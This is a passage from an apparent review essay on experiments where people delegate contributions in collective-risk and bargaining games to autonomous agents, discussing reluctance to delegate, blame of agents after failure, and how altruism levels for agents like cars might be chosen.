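Nikolíc and colleagues fear that overburdened participants give up. The most direct evidence on this comes from Terrucha and colleagues, who gave their groups an unannounced second game. Among groups that played directly, those that had failed in the first game contributed less in the second than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues conclude that groups limited to contributions of 0, 2 or 4 gave up on the target after losing to free-riders.

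Only seven of the groups that played directly had failed, so the evidence for that conclusion is limited. The change in each person's contribution from one game to the next also didn't differ significantly between failed and successful groups. The failed groups may simply have contained people who gave little in both games.

By contrast, people in failed groups who had used agents raised their contributions sharply for the second game, although their groups had been less equal. They may have seen a low contribution as a programming mistake rather than a betrayal, or decided more calmly because they weren't reacting round by round. Part of the rise is probably just correction, since groups that fell short had a reason to give more, just as those that overshot had a reason to give less.

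The people who configured agents for Fernández Domingos and colleagues also showed little desire to retaliate. About 41% of the agents were compensators, which give more when others give less, and only 10.4% were reciprocators, which give less when others do. But when there is a 90% risk of losing everything, making up for a free-rider can be in one's own interest. A household has no such incentive when it is asked to do its washing at a different time because a neighbour won't.

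Participants in these games can give less but can't leave, so their attitude to delegation is also relevant. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, an earlier version of the 2022 study, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) report that most participants who had used an agent would rather play themselves next time, despite the higher success rate with agents. More of those who had configured their own agent were willing to use one again. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found a similar reluctance among 243 people in a bargaining game. They preferred an AI adviser, although groups gained most when the AI acted for them.

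*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, suggests that very unequal results could put people off delegation even where it would help most. A wish for control would also explain reluctance to delegate, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

RC Trust reports that in all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegation had earned them more money. If drivers or households behave the same way, those whose agents sacrifice the most will be the first to take back control. The group would then lose its most altruistic agents, and the remaining agents would have to make more of the sacrifices.

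People may also blame the agents when a group fails. In the mixed groups of three people and three agents, 80% of participants whose group had failed thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed slightly more. An altruistic agent could therefore contribute its share and still lose the goodwill of the people in its group.

### Small groups and small stakes

One member matters more in a group of six than in a city. In the game of Fernández Domingos and colleagues, a fair contribution is a sixth of the target, and withholding it usually decides the outcome. One car among ten thousand has almost no effect, so self-interest supports cooperation much less in the city than in the laboratory.

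Laboratory experiments may also understate how hard it is to keep cooperating. Participants give up small sums for less than an hour, while a commuter would have to accept the detour for years. Many of the participants were students or online volunteers, and the Dutch motorists were answering a hypothetical question.

Owners may not choose the altruism level themselves. De Melo expects such decisions to be shared by governments, manufacturers and owners, who have competing interests. In studies of accidents, people want other people's cars to save as many lives as possible but their own car to protect the driver. If they feel the same way about traffic jams, they will favour a high altruism level for every car except their own.
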